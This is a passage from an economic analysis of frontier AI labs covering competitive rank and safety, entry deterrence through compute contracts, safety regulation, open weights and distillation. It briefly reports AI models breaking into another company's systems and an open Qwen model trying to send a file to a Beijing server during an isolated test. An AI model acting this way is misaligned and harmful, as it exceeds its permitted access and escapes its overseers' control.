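These comparisons have an identification problem because they can't separate the effect of a lab's rank from the effects of its other characteristics. Anthropic and Meta differ in rank, but also in their founders, stated missions and customers. Dario Amodei left OpenAI partly because he doubted its conviction about safety, and he attracted people who shared his concerns. Anthropic might therefore have been unusually careful even if it had ranked fifth. With only five labs and at least as many differences between them, no statistical method can determine how much each difference matters.

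Incidents and regulation add to the problem. OpenAI slowed down after its models broke into another company, an embarrassment that any laboratory would want to avoid repeating, whether it was ahead or behind. Anthropic acted while calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington, so it may have hoped to influence the rules or to be ready for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes dictate its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

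Following one firm over time removes some of these differences, because its founders and mission change slowly. OpenAI had a comfortable lead in early 2023, when it released GPT-4 after about six months of safety work. By April 2025 the race was much closer. OpenAI published its clause about rivals on April 15, during the roughly two weeks when Google held the lead. That month, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model.

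That sequence fits the prediction that a shrinking lead weakens safety work, but the rest of OpenAI's history doesn't. OpenAI failed to deliver the promised computing power while it was still ahead, and it became more cautious in 2026, after losing the lead. Incidents and more dangerous models explain that caution better than OpenAI's rank does.

Anthropic's history is just as mixed. It dropped its unilateral promise in February 2026, citing competitors, and delayed a new generation of models in November, when it was ahead. But its models had already led by one measure in June, and when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Its lead was therefore not enough to make it slow down. Amodei attributes the delay to AI advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

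A better test could come in January. If a rival overtakes Anthropic before then and the company still extends its delay, that will suggest its leaders' convictions matter more than its rank. If it resumes training early because it has fallen behind, that will support Kaplan's February explanation.

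## Entry deterrence through computing capacity and safety rules

Anthropic has to keep paying for most of its computing power while it delays training its next models, because it can't cancel the contracts. These commitments are a burden, but they could also discourage newcomers. Economists call it entry deterrence when an incumbent takes a costly step that makes entry unprofitable for others. Critics accuse the leading labs of also deterring entry by supporting safety rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

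### When capacity keeps a newcomer out

In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argues that existing firms can deter entry by building so much capacity that a newcomer would lose money. They may leave some of it idle until someone enters, because potential entrants fear that the existing firms would then use it all and drive down the price.

A sensible newcomer would ask whether the incumbent would carry out its threat. Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979, published as a journal article in 1980) treats the incumbent's early decisions as a way to influence what the newcomer expects to happen after entry. Capacity deters entry only if its cost is sunk (the firm can't recover it) and owning the capacity makes the firm produce more after entry than it otherwise would. AUEB's lecture notes, *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, attribute the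 idle capacity in Spence's model to a threat that the incumbent would not carry out.

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 30 to build and nothing to run. The price is 90 minus the total number of units the firms use, and a newcomer pays 150 to set up. An incumbent facing no threat of entry would build 30 units and earn 900. But a newcomer could then profitably add 15 units. If the incumbent builds 36, the newcomer's best choice is to add 12 units, which would earn 144, too little to cover the setup cost.

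| Incumbent builds | Share of cost it can recover | Units it would use after entry | Newcomer's profit from entering | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 30 | 75, so it enters | 450 |
| 36 | None | 36 | −6, so it stays out | 864 |
| 36 | Half | 30 | 75, so it enters | 360 |
| 36 | All | 20 | 250, so it enters | 400 |

Resale defeats the strategy because the incumbent would rather sell some units than use them to compete for customers. The newcomer knows this and enters. In this example, 36 units or more will keep the newcomer out only if the incumbent can recover less than about 22% of their cost. Building 50 units would be pointless even if the incumbent could recover nothing, because it would never want to use more than 40 against a newcomer.

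Deliberate deterrence makes sense only when the setup cost is between 100 and 225. Above 225, the newcomer stays out even if the incumbent ignores it, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls blockaded entry. Below 100, no believable amount of capacity would keep the newcomer out, which the lecture calls accommodated entry.

### Three reasons to build a data center

A firm that builds computing capacity to meet demand would build the same amount even if no rival could enter the market. A firm that preempts a rival takes something the rival needs, such as the only spare grid connection in a region, and this works even if the firm never uses it. A firm that deters a rival leaves it free to build but ensures that it would earn too little to make entry worthwhile.

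Idle capacity suggests deterrence or preemption, while shortages for customers suggest that the firm is struggling to meet demand. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes shortages at Anthropic so serious that the company tightened subscribers' limits during peak hours. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a "compute-constrained environment" and admits that it has underestimated its needs in the past, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

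Anthropic also pays extra to get computing power quickly, which a firm with idle chips would have no reason to do. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that the company used $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its long contracts.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Deterring entrants would require committing to more capacity than it expected to use, so this planning also suggests that deterrence is not the aim. This is the company's own account, but its customers could see the capacity shortages.

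Anthropic's capacity might still work as a threat, though not a very believable one. Most of its computing bill goes to research (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If a newcomer appeared, the company could use its research chips to serve customers and cut prices, but it would then fall behind OpenAI and Google.

Deliberate deterrence also seems uncommon elsewhere. In 38 chemical industries, incumbents rarely built excess capacity to keep others out, and they invested much as entrants did.

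### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of future commitments on November 2, 2026, mostly for computing power and the buildings, chips and electricity it requires. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about half of this is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. An amendment eight days after the disclosure raised the total to $900.9 billion.

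Some of the contracts are easier for Anthropic to leave than others. The cloud figures in the table come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The other figures come from an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

| Supplier | Amount, billions of dollars | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|
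| Google | At least 121.3, to 2033 | It pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least 110.0, to 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9, to 2033 | If Microsoft breaches, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About 161.2 | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to 84.5, to 2029 | Mostly on 90 days' notice |

Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise money, or comes with a right to terminate. The remaining amount, about $682 billion or 76%, has no such conditions or termination rights.

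A commitment that Anthropic can't cancel is only partly sunk if someone else will take over the capacity. Chips are easy to rent out while they are scarce, but they lose value as better ones appear. A building keeps its value longer because the next tenant can install different chips. Power commitments are harder to get out of because some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts last 20 years, compared with five for its Broadcom leases, and require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud minimums may be even harder to recover if the providers don't let Anthropic sublet what it rents.

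The market for spare computing capacity is large. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, rents computing power to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to *扎男服输，AI大厂开始“分流* (凤凰网, 2026). Meta has been planning a cloud business to sell its excess capacity, according to *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes smaller firms renting out theirs. By Dixit's reasoning, an incumbent that could rent out its chips this easily would probably make room for a newcomer instead of flooding the market.

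Resale would be much harder in a slump, when many labs would have spare chips at once. Anthropic would still owe the minimums, so serving one more customer would cost it almost nothing, and it would have a strong incentive to cut prices. Its commitments could therefore deter some entrants even if it never intended them to. But Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A newcomer with a better model could win them quickly.

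### Whether entry has stopped

Firms are still entering. Meta reached the frontier late, and Moonshot AI is only a short time behind it. But new entrants tend to be rich already or to have started years ago. This looks more like blockaded entry than deterrence, since training a frontier model would cost too much for most firms even if the leaders had built only the computing capacity they needed.

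SpaceX shows that computing capacity alone isn't enough to keep a firm competing in frontier AI. It has plenty of chips and is planning to spend $74 billion on new sites in Texas and Arizona. But it has disbanded the team behind its image generator, and Elon Musk briefly renamed an internal chat group to say that the company sells computing power because it can't compete. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rent from these two rivals now brings in more than half of the company's revenue. Musk has also said that SpaceX might want its capacity back, so its retreat may be temporary.

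The larger effect of long commitments on safety may be the pressure they put on the lab that signed them. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic says in its prospectus that to pay, it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." At the end of September, it had enough cash and credit to cover about two years at that rate, so it could fund a short delay, but a pause of several years would be much harder to survive.

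### How a cost can help the firm that pays it

A firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). In their argument, the firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, so long as it doesn't lose too many sales. It doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of business.

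In the classic example, large, mechanized American coal companies were accused of agreeing to high union wages because these would hurt small mines that relied on manual labor. A lab might similarly buy so many chips that the price rises for everyone else.

Safety rules could work the same way because the cost of an audit doesn't grow in proportion to sales. Suppose a rule costs every firm $50 million a year. A leader that sells a billion units pays 5 cents per unit, while a rival that sells 50 million pays $1. If small rivals set the market price and need $1 more per unit to stay in business, the leader gains up to 95 cents on each unit it still sells.

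But if other large labs set the price, it rises by only about 5 cents and the leader gains nothing. If the small rivals are exempt, the leader pays $50 million and gets no benefit. Frontier AI is closer to these two cases, since competition among the leading labs and from open-weight models, many of them from China, is the main thing keeping the leading labs' prices down.

### The critics' case

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes the accusation most fully in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He writes that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size "are not public protections: They are barriers to entry." He argues that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that a ten-person startup couldn't cope with complicated compliance rules.

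Miller is especially worried that regulators could suppress open-source models, which let small firms build products without training a model of their own. Those firms would then have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. He quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival AI company Cohere, argues that the proposed cooperation would let "market-dominant" labs "define the rules and safety standards" (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Mills also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which critics fear could exclude open-source developers. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models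 threaten their sales.

This is a fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant firms shape its rules to protect themselves. Gomez and other competitors have an interest in lighter rules, so their motives can be questioned too.

### Who the state laws cover

The strongest reply to Miller's example is that a ten-person startup is usually exempt from safety rules. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists three state laws that Anthropic supported. The main duties in all three apply only to large developers.

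| Law | Main threshold | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
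| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The computing threshold by itself exempts nearly every startup from the safety rules. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Newer chips lower that cost, but a developer that can afford to train such a model can usually afford some safety tests.

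The thresholds don't remove the problem for medium-sized labs. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of annual revenue for a lab that has just reached $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Small firms can also suffer indirectly if a law discourages a large developer from releasing an open model they rely on.

The critics' argument applies better to Amodei's newer proposal than to the state laws. The proposal would require outside testing of every model above a computing threshold for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it would let the government block a release. The essay compares this to aircraft certification, in which regulators can also reverse an approval. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can withdraw it, but a developer that has published the weights can't get them back. The same rule would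 therefore burden open developers more, even if it wasn't intended to harm them.

### Telling the motives apart

Labs may also want common rules to ease the pressure to cut safety. In the earlier example of two labs that both rush, a rule requiring both to test would be worth $2 billion to each, even though it would keep no rival out of the market. A lab's profit from a rule therefore doesn't prove that it wants to burden smaller rivals.

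The two motives do predict different behavior:

| Issue | A lab that wants to burden rivals | A lab that wants to ease the race |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that binds only itself | Opposes it | May accept it, but would prefer a rule for all its close rivals |
| Thresholds | Wants them low enough to catch small firms | Accepts high ones that catch every leading lab |
| Open weights | Wants limits even on harmless models | Wants the same danger tests for open and closed models |
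| A bill amended to exempt small firms | Loses interest | Keeps supporting it |

Anthropic's record on state laws fits the right-hand column better because it supported bills that bind it and its largest competitors but exempt startups. Its policy on self-imposed limits fits that column too. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral promise about training but kept asking for common rules.

Anthropic's motives are harder to read on other issues. It favors controls on chip exports, which hold back Chinese competitors at little direct cost to itself, but the security argument for them is also serious. Miller recalls that Amodei once told senators that open-source AI was going down "a very dangerous path", but his 2026 proposal has no separate ban on open models, and its tests depend on computing power and danger. If legislators offered to exempt open models that pass the same tests, Anthropic's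 response would be a clearer sign of its motives.

OpenAI, a market leader, has not consistently supported regulation. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose models as inherently high-risk while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic, then much smaller than any of them, asked for changes and later told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

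OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which suggests that it expected the bill to be mainly a burden. It would have had good reason to support the bill if it had seen it as a useful barrier against rivals. By September 2026, after its own models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI was calling for international technical standards under American leadership. That call could reflect new evidence of danger, a wish to replace varied state laws with one standard, or both.

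Federal lobbying records list the bills and issues a company lobbied on and its total spending, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million.

Leading AI labs and their executives have funded opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, which is hard to explain as a joint plan to shut out small competitors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards.

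Capture would be more likely in a standards body run by the largest labs than in the state laws. Legislators debate thresholds in public, but a technical committee can favor its members through details that few outsiders notice, such as a test that works only on models hosted on a company's own servers.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont faced the same suspicion over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont called the theory unproven but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

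DuPont fought controls on CFCs for more than a decade. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but DuPont helped organize industry opposition to wider limits. It also looked for substitutes, but cut back that work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The likely substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal.

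In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the chemicals. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. On March 15 a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

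James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasize what DuPont could gain from international rules on CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with many producers, while substitutes required the kind of research DuPont was good at. The rules would create a market for the substitutes and prevent foreign competitors from undercutting them with CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans suspected American producers of secretly having substitutes ready.

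In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson doubts that a secret lead in substitutes explains DuPont's change of position. DuPont had neglected that research for years, and it had reason to fear that the United States would regulate alone, leaving its foreign rivals unrestricted. DuPont also refused a ban just three weeks before it changed position in March 1988, which a company with a long-laid plan to profit from one is unlikely to have done. DuPont's stake in substitutes probably made it easier to give up CFCs, while the scientific evidence and the threat of regulation determined when it did so.

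The treaty worked whatever DuPont's motive was, so a rule that serves a company's interests can still greatly reduce harm. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and according to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world. DuPont's interest did the public little damage because the treaty limited DuPont's own dangerous product and governments could measure how much of it each country made. An AI rule that limits what the largest labs themselves may train or release has a similar advantage, though a model's danger is much harder to measure than gas production.

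A company's motives still affect the details of regulation, because it will prefer rules that favor what it plans to sell next. DuPont's main replacements for chlorofluorocarbons included hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to phase those down too.

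## Openness: when firms publish models and findings

Safety rules might discourage firms from releasing open models, but many firms keep their models closed for commercial reasons anyway. Others give away models that were very expensive to train. A lab can also publish some of its work and withhold the rest, so asking whether it is "open" isn't enough.

### Four things a lab can publish

People usually call a model open if anyone can download its weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers often call their models open in this sense while withholding other important parts, such as the training data. People also can't learn from the weights how to build the next model. A lab can separately publish its capability research, its safety research, and information about its unreleased models.

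| What a lab can publish | Commercial reason to publish | Commercial reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | More people use and improve the model | Others can run it without paying the lab |
| Capability research | Good researchers want credit for their work | Rivals can copy the methods |
| Safety research | It improves the lab's reputation and may prevent a rival's accident | It improves rivals' products and may embarrass the lab |
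| Information about unreleased models | Customers and investors may wait for them | Rivals learn what they have to beat |

A firm's incentives to publish can differ between models, training methods and safety research. Meta can give away a model to attract developers and still keep its training methods secret, while Anthropic publishes safety research but keeps its model weights private.

Announcing a model before releasing it can backfire. In October 2026, two smaller labs, Reflection and Mistral, announced benchmark scores for new models before publishing the weights. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Meta then released the weights of a better model before either lab released its own.

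### Reasons to open a model and to close it

A firm gains when products that customers use alongside its own become cheaper. Cloud companies rent out computers, so free models bring them business. Some signed an open letter in July 2026 that praised open weights for strengthening competition. Amazon and Microsoft have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) thinks they mainly want to route customers to whichever model suits the task.

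Opening a model can also make it a standard. Developers have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the experience they gained may make them reluctant to switch. A lab that is behind can benefit from outsiders' improvements, and publishing may help a lab recruit. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that openness may also be a way for Chinese firms to compete under trade restrictions.

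The main commercial reason to close a model is to earn money from it. A developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that big companies have other services to sell, but "for small companies, the model itself is all they have." Closing a model also makes it harder to imitate and easier to protect from misuse.

Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring its developer $1 billion, through outside improvements and cheaper AI for its other products. If the model is the best available, the developer could earn $10 billion by selling access, so it keeps the weights private. If free models are nearly as good, selling access might earn only $200 million, so the developer publishes the weights. A startup with no other products might gain only $100 million from publishing, so it would keep its model closed even when it is behind. Leaders therefore have an incentive to keep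 their models closed, while followers have an incentive to publish theirs if they have other products to sell.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that a major language model that beat the best open one by 10 points on a 100-point benchmark was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other companies. These are correlations, and better models may also stay closed because they are more dangerous.

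In Habibi's model, the largest firms may be less open than medium-sized ones, because a firm that owns most of the products that use AI can improve its model without outside help. A firm that owns very few of these products also has little reason to be open, since it gains little from improvements. A leader well ahead of open models may want to slow their progress, which would give it a selfish reason to support rules against them.

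Openness can also depend on how easily customers can leave. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a developer whose customer adapts its model and later gets an offer from a rival. In this setting, published information makes both firms' models easier to adapt, but experience with the first model helps only with that one.

- If experience matters little, the developer can't keep the customer. It opens fully and charges a high fee while it can.
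- If experience matters more, the developer keeps the high fee and restricts openness to make switching harder.
- If experience matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use. It can then be more open, because the customer has learned too much to want to leave.

A law requiring full openness can backfire in the last case. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its fee, and the customer may do less with the model than before.

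### What the labs have released

OpenAI became more secretive as its models improved. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing possible misuse. It never published the weights of GPT-3, released in 2020, and much of the industry then closed its models too, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, and gave competition and safety as reasons.

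Meta did the opposite with its Llama models, whose weights were widely available from 2023 through 2025. This fits the prediction well, since Meta was behind OpenAI and earned its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2023 that he did not expect much revenue from Llama in the near term but wanted to build the technology into every Meta product.

In August 2025 OpenAI, one of the leading firms, released open-weight models called gpt-oss. They were weaker than its best models, which stayed closed, and good free models from China already existed. The prediction that leaders stay closed therefore works better for individual models than for whole firms.

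Meta's decision to release Muse Spark without the weights in April 2026 is harder to explain, because it was still behind the leaders. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that in September Meta would not say whether it would open the next version. By then Meta was also selling access to its models, so it had more to lose by giving them away.

In October 2026 Meta kept its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, closed and released the weights of a weaker one, Muse Spark Open. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for keeping the stronger model private. Lambert ranks the open model behind Chinese models that had been free for months, so Meta gave up little revenue by releasing it. The open model's license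 also requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate separate terms.

Moonshot AI announced its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23, 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release of the weights in early November. Moonshot is a follower, but it is also a startup that sells access to its models, so one would expect it to keep its best model closed. A shortage of chips may be part of the explanation, because a lab that can't serve every customer loses less when other companies run its model. Open weights also let foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China run the model on their own computers.

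Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights on November 16. The model led on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, according to a Korean summary, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). On one coding test it scored 48.5, against 67.2 for Moonshot's open model (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba earns money by hosting its models, and other hosts could undercut it if the weights were free. This gave it a reason to keep the model closed, even though a follower with a large cloud business would be expected to open it. Alibaba also cut its prices and plans to open smaller Qwen4 models, which resembles the low-fee strategy that Xu and colleagues describe.

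| Release | Developer's position | Weights | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023 | Leader | Closed | Yes |
| Meta's Llama, 2023–2025 | Follower with other products | Open | Yes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Leader releasing weaker models | Open | Only model by model |
| Meta's Muse Spark, April 2026 | Follower with other products | Closed | No |
| Meta's Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Close to the leaders | Closed | Yes |
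| Meta's Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Weaker than Meta's best model | Open | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Follower that mainly sells its models | Open | By rank, but not by business |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, 2026 | Follower with other products | Closed | No |

A model's potential earnings seem to matter more than its developer's rank in the decision to publish. They are less useful for prediction, though, because outsiders often learn them only after the firm has decided.

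### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully protect it, because rivals can learn from its answers. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's outputs and trains another model to imitate them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes such projects, including one in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can transfer selected skills cheaply.

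Distillation reduces the reward for being first. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on a model that earns $300 million a month until a rival matches it. With a ten-month lead, the lab makes $1 billion in profit. If distillation shortens the lead to six months, the lab loses $200 million. A lab that expects this has less reason to race to build the model, but also has less time to test the next one before rivals catch up.

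Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, Lawfare reports. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so it could easily pass for that of an ordinary heavy user. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

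Distillation is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. When American officials raised the issue in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data. Each side has an interest in having its answer believed. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models.

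The dispute gives leading labs a reason to reveal less of what their models produce. A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for training a rival model. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its models from users since it released o1 in 2024, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But outside researchers also need that reasoning to check whether a model is deceiving people. A lab could go further and use its best model only for its own research, keeping it from both rivals and outside researchers.

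Better enforcement against fraudulent accounts would weaken this incentive, because labs could then show honest users more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects distilled models to lose their advantage as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### If every lab published its findings immediately

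Distillation lets rivals catch up later, but full publication would keep any lab from getting ahead. Gan proves that this would remove both of the labs' reasons to race, because they could no longer take the prize from rivals or ignore most of the danger their speed creates.

In this ideal case, every lab publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, so all the labs have the same knowledge and finish on the same date. Suppose there are three labs, and the hazard would rise by three percentage points if all of them finished a month earlier. The table compares what one lab gains and loses by moving its own finishing date a month earlier, using the numbers in Gan's main scenario.

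| | Private findings | Published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Added hazard that the lab counts | 1% | 3% |
| Gain from earlier income | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Gain from better odds of winning the prize | 2.5% | 0 |
| Lab's choice | Speed up | Slow down |

When labs keep their findings private, a lab that rushes gets ahead of the others and adds only a third of the hazard that would result if they all rushed. If they publish, a lab can finish a month earlier only if every lab does, so it faces all the added hazard without improving its odds of winning. The labs therefore slow to the pace that the best common rule would set, even though no rule limits their speed.

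Real publication would differ from this ideal partly because of delay. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, which brings back part of the contest. In Gan's main scenario, a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic.

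Private research also brings back the contest between labs. A lab could publish its older methods while secretly using better ones, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

The third difference is that Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read published findings. If American labs published everything and Chinese labs didn't, American labs could lose the lead that gives them some room to slow down together. Sharing findings just among American labs would avoid this only if the findings didn't leak. Chinese labs' open weights don't solve the problem, because they reveal a finished model but not all the research behind it.

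Gan presents the result as a benchmark and doesn't argue that labs would publish without being required to. Each lab would be better off reading its rivals' findings and hiding its own, so a law or an agreement would have to require publication.

Companies have sometimes shared technical advances voluntarily. Habibi mentions the ironmakers of Cleveland in northern England, who freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces in the 19th century. But these were mostly small firms with limited research of their own, and none could expect to win the whole market with a better furnace.

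### Weights that nobody can recall

Gan's model treats loss of human control over AI as the danger, so the model leaves out deliberate misuse, which openness can make worse. A developer can't cut off criminals who have already downloaded its model's weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that users can also modify the safeguards directly.

Developers can only partly remove dangerous skills from a model before release. Moonshot took material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking, and anyone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

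The harm from releasing a model depends on what attackers could use instead. Suppose a lab withholds its model's weights for six months, but an equally capable open model appears after one month. Withholding the weights delays attackers by one month, while people who wanted to use the lab's model to defend their own computers may have to wait longer or switch to the open one.

The risk of misuse is a better reason for a leader to keep its model closed than for a follower, because nobody else offers an equivalent to the leader's model. But the leader also stands to earn the most by staying closed, so that choice is weak evidence of its motives. Its treatment of old models is better evidence. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private for years after better open models were available, which is hard to explain by fear of misuse.

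Open weights also help outsiders find problems. According to Stan, Cohere said in October 2026 that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which develops Qwen, but other researchers can download the same model and check the claim.

### Sharing safety research

Published safety research is a public good in the economic sense. Every lab can use it, including those that did not help fund it, so labs may do too little of it. Publishing finished research costs little, but a lab may still keep it private because the findings could make competitors' products more reliable, reveal how a new model works, or give evidence to people who sue the lab.

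A leading lab may publish anyway because an accident at a careless rival could ruin the leader too. Suppose publishing a method for detecting deception would help competitors improve and cost the lab $20 million in lost sales, but would also reduce the chance of an industry-wide disaster by 0.01 percentage points. A lab worth $500 billion would gain $50 million from the reduced risk, so it publishes. A lab worth $50 billion would gain only $5 million, so it keeps the method secret.

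The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the member of a group with the most at stake may provide a public good for everyone, while smaller members contribute little. But a small firm that wants a reputation for safety can also gain from sharing its work. Volvo, a much smaller carmaker than GM or Ford, let competitors use its 1959 design for the three-point seat belt.

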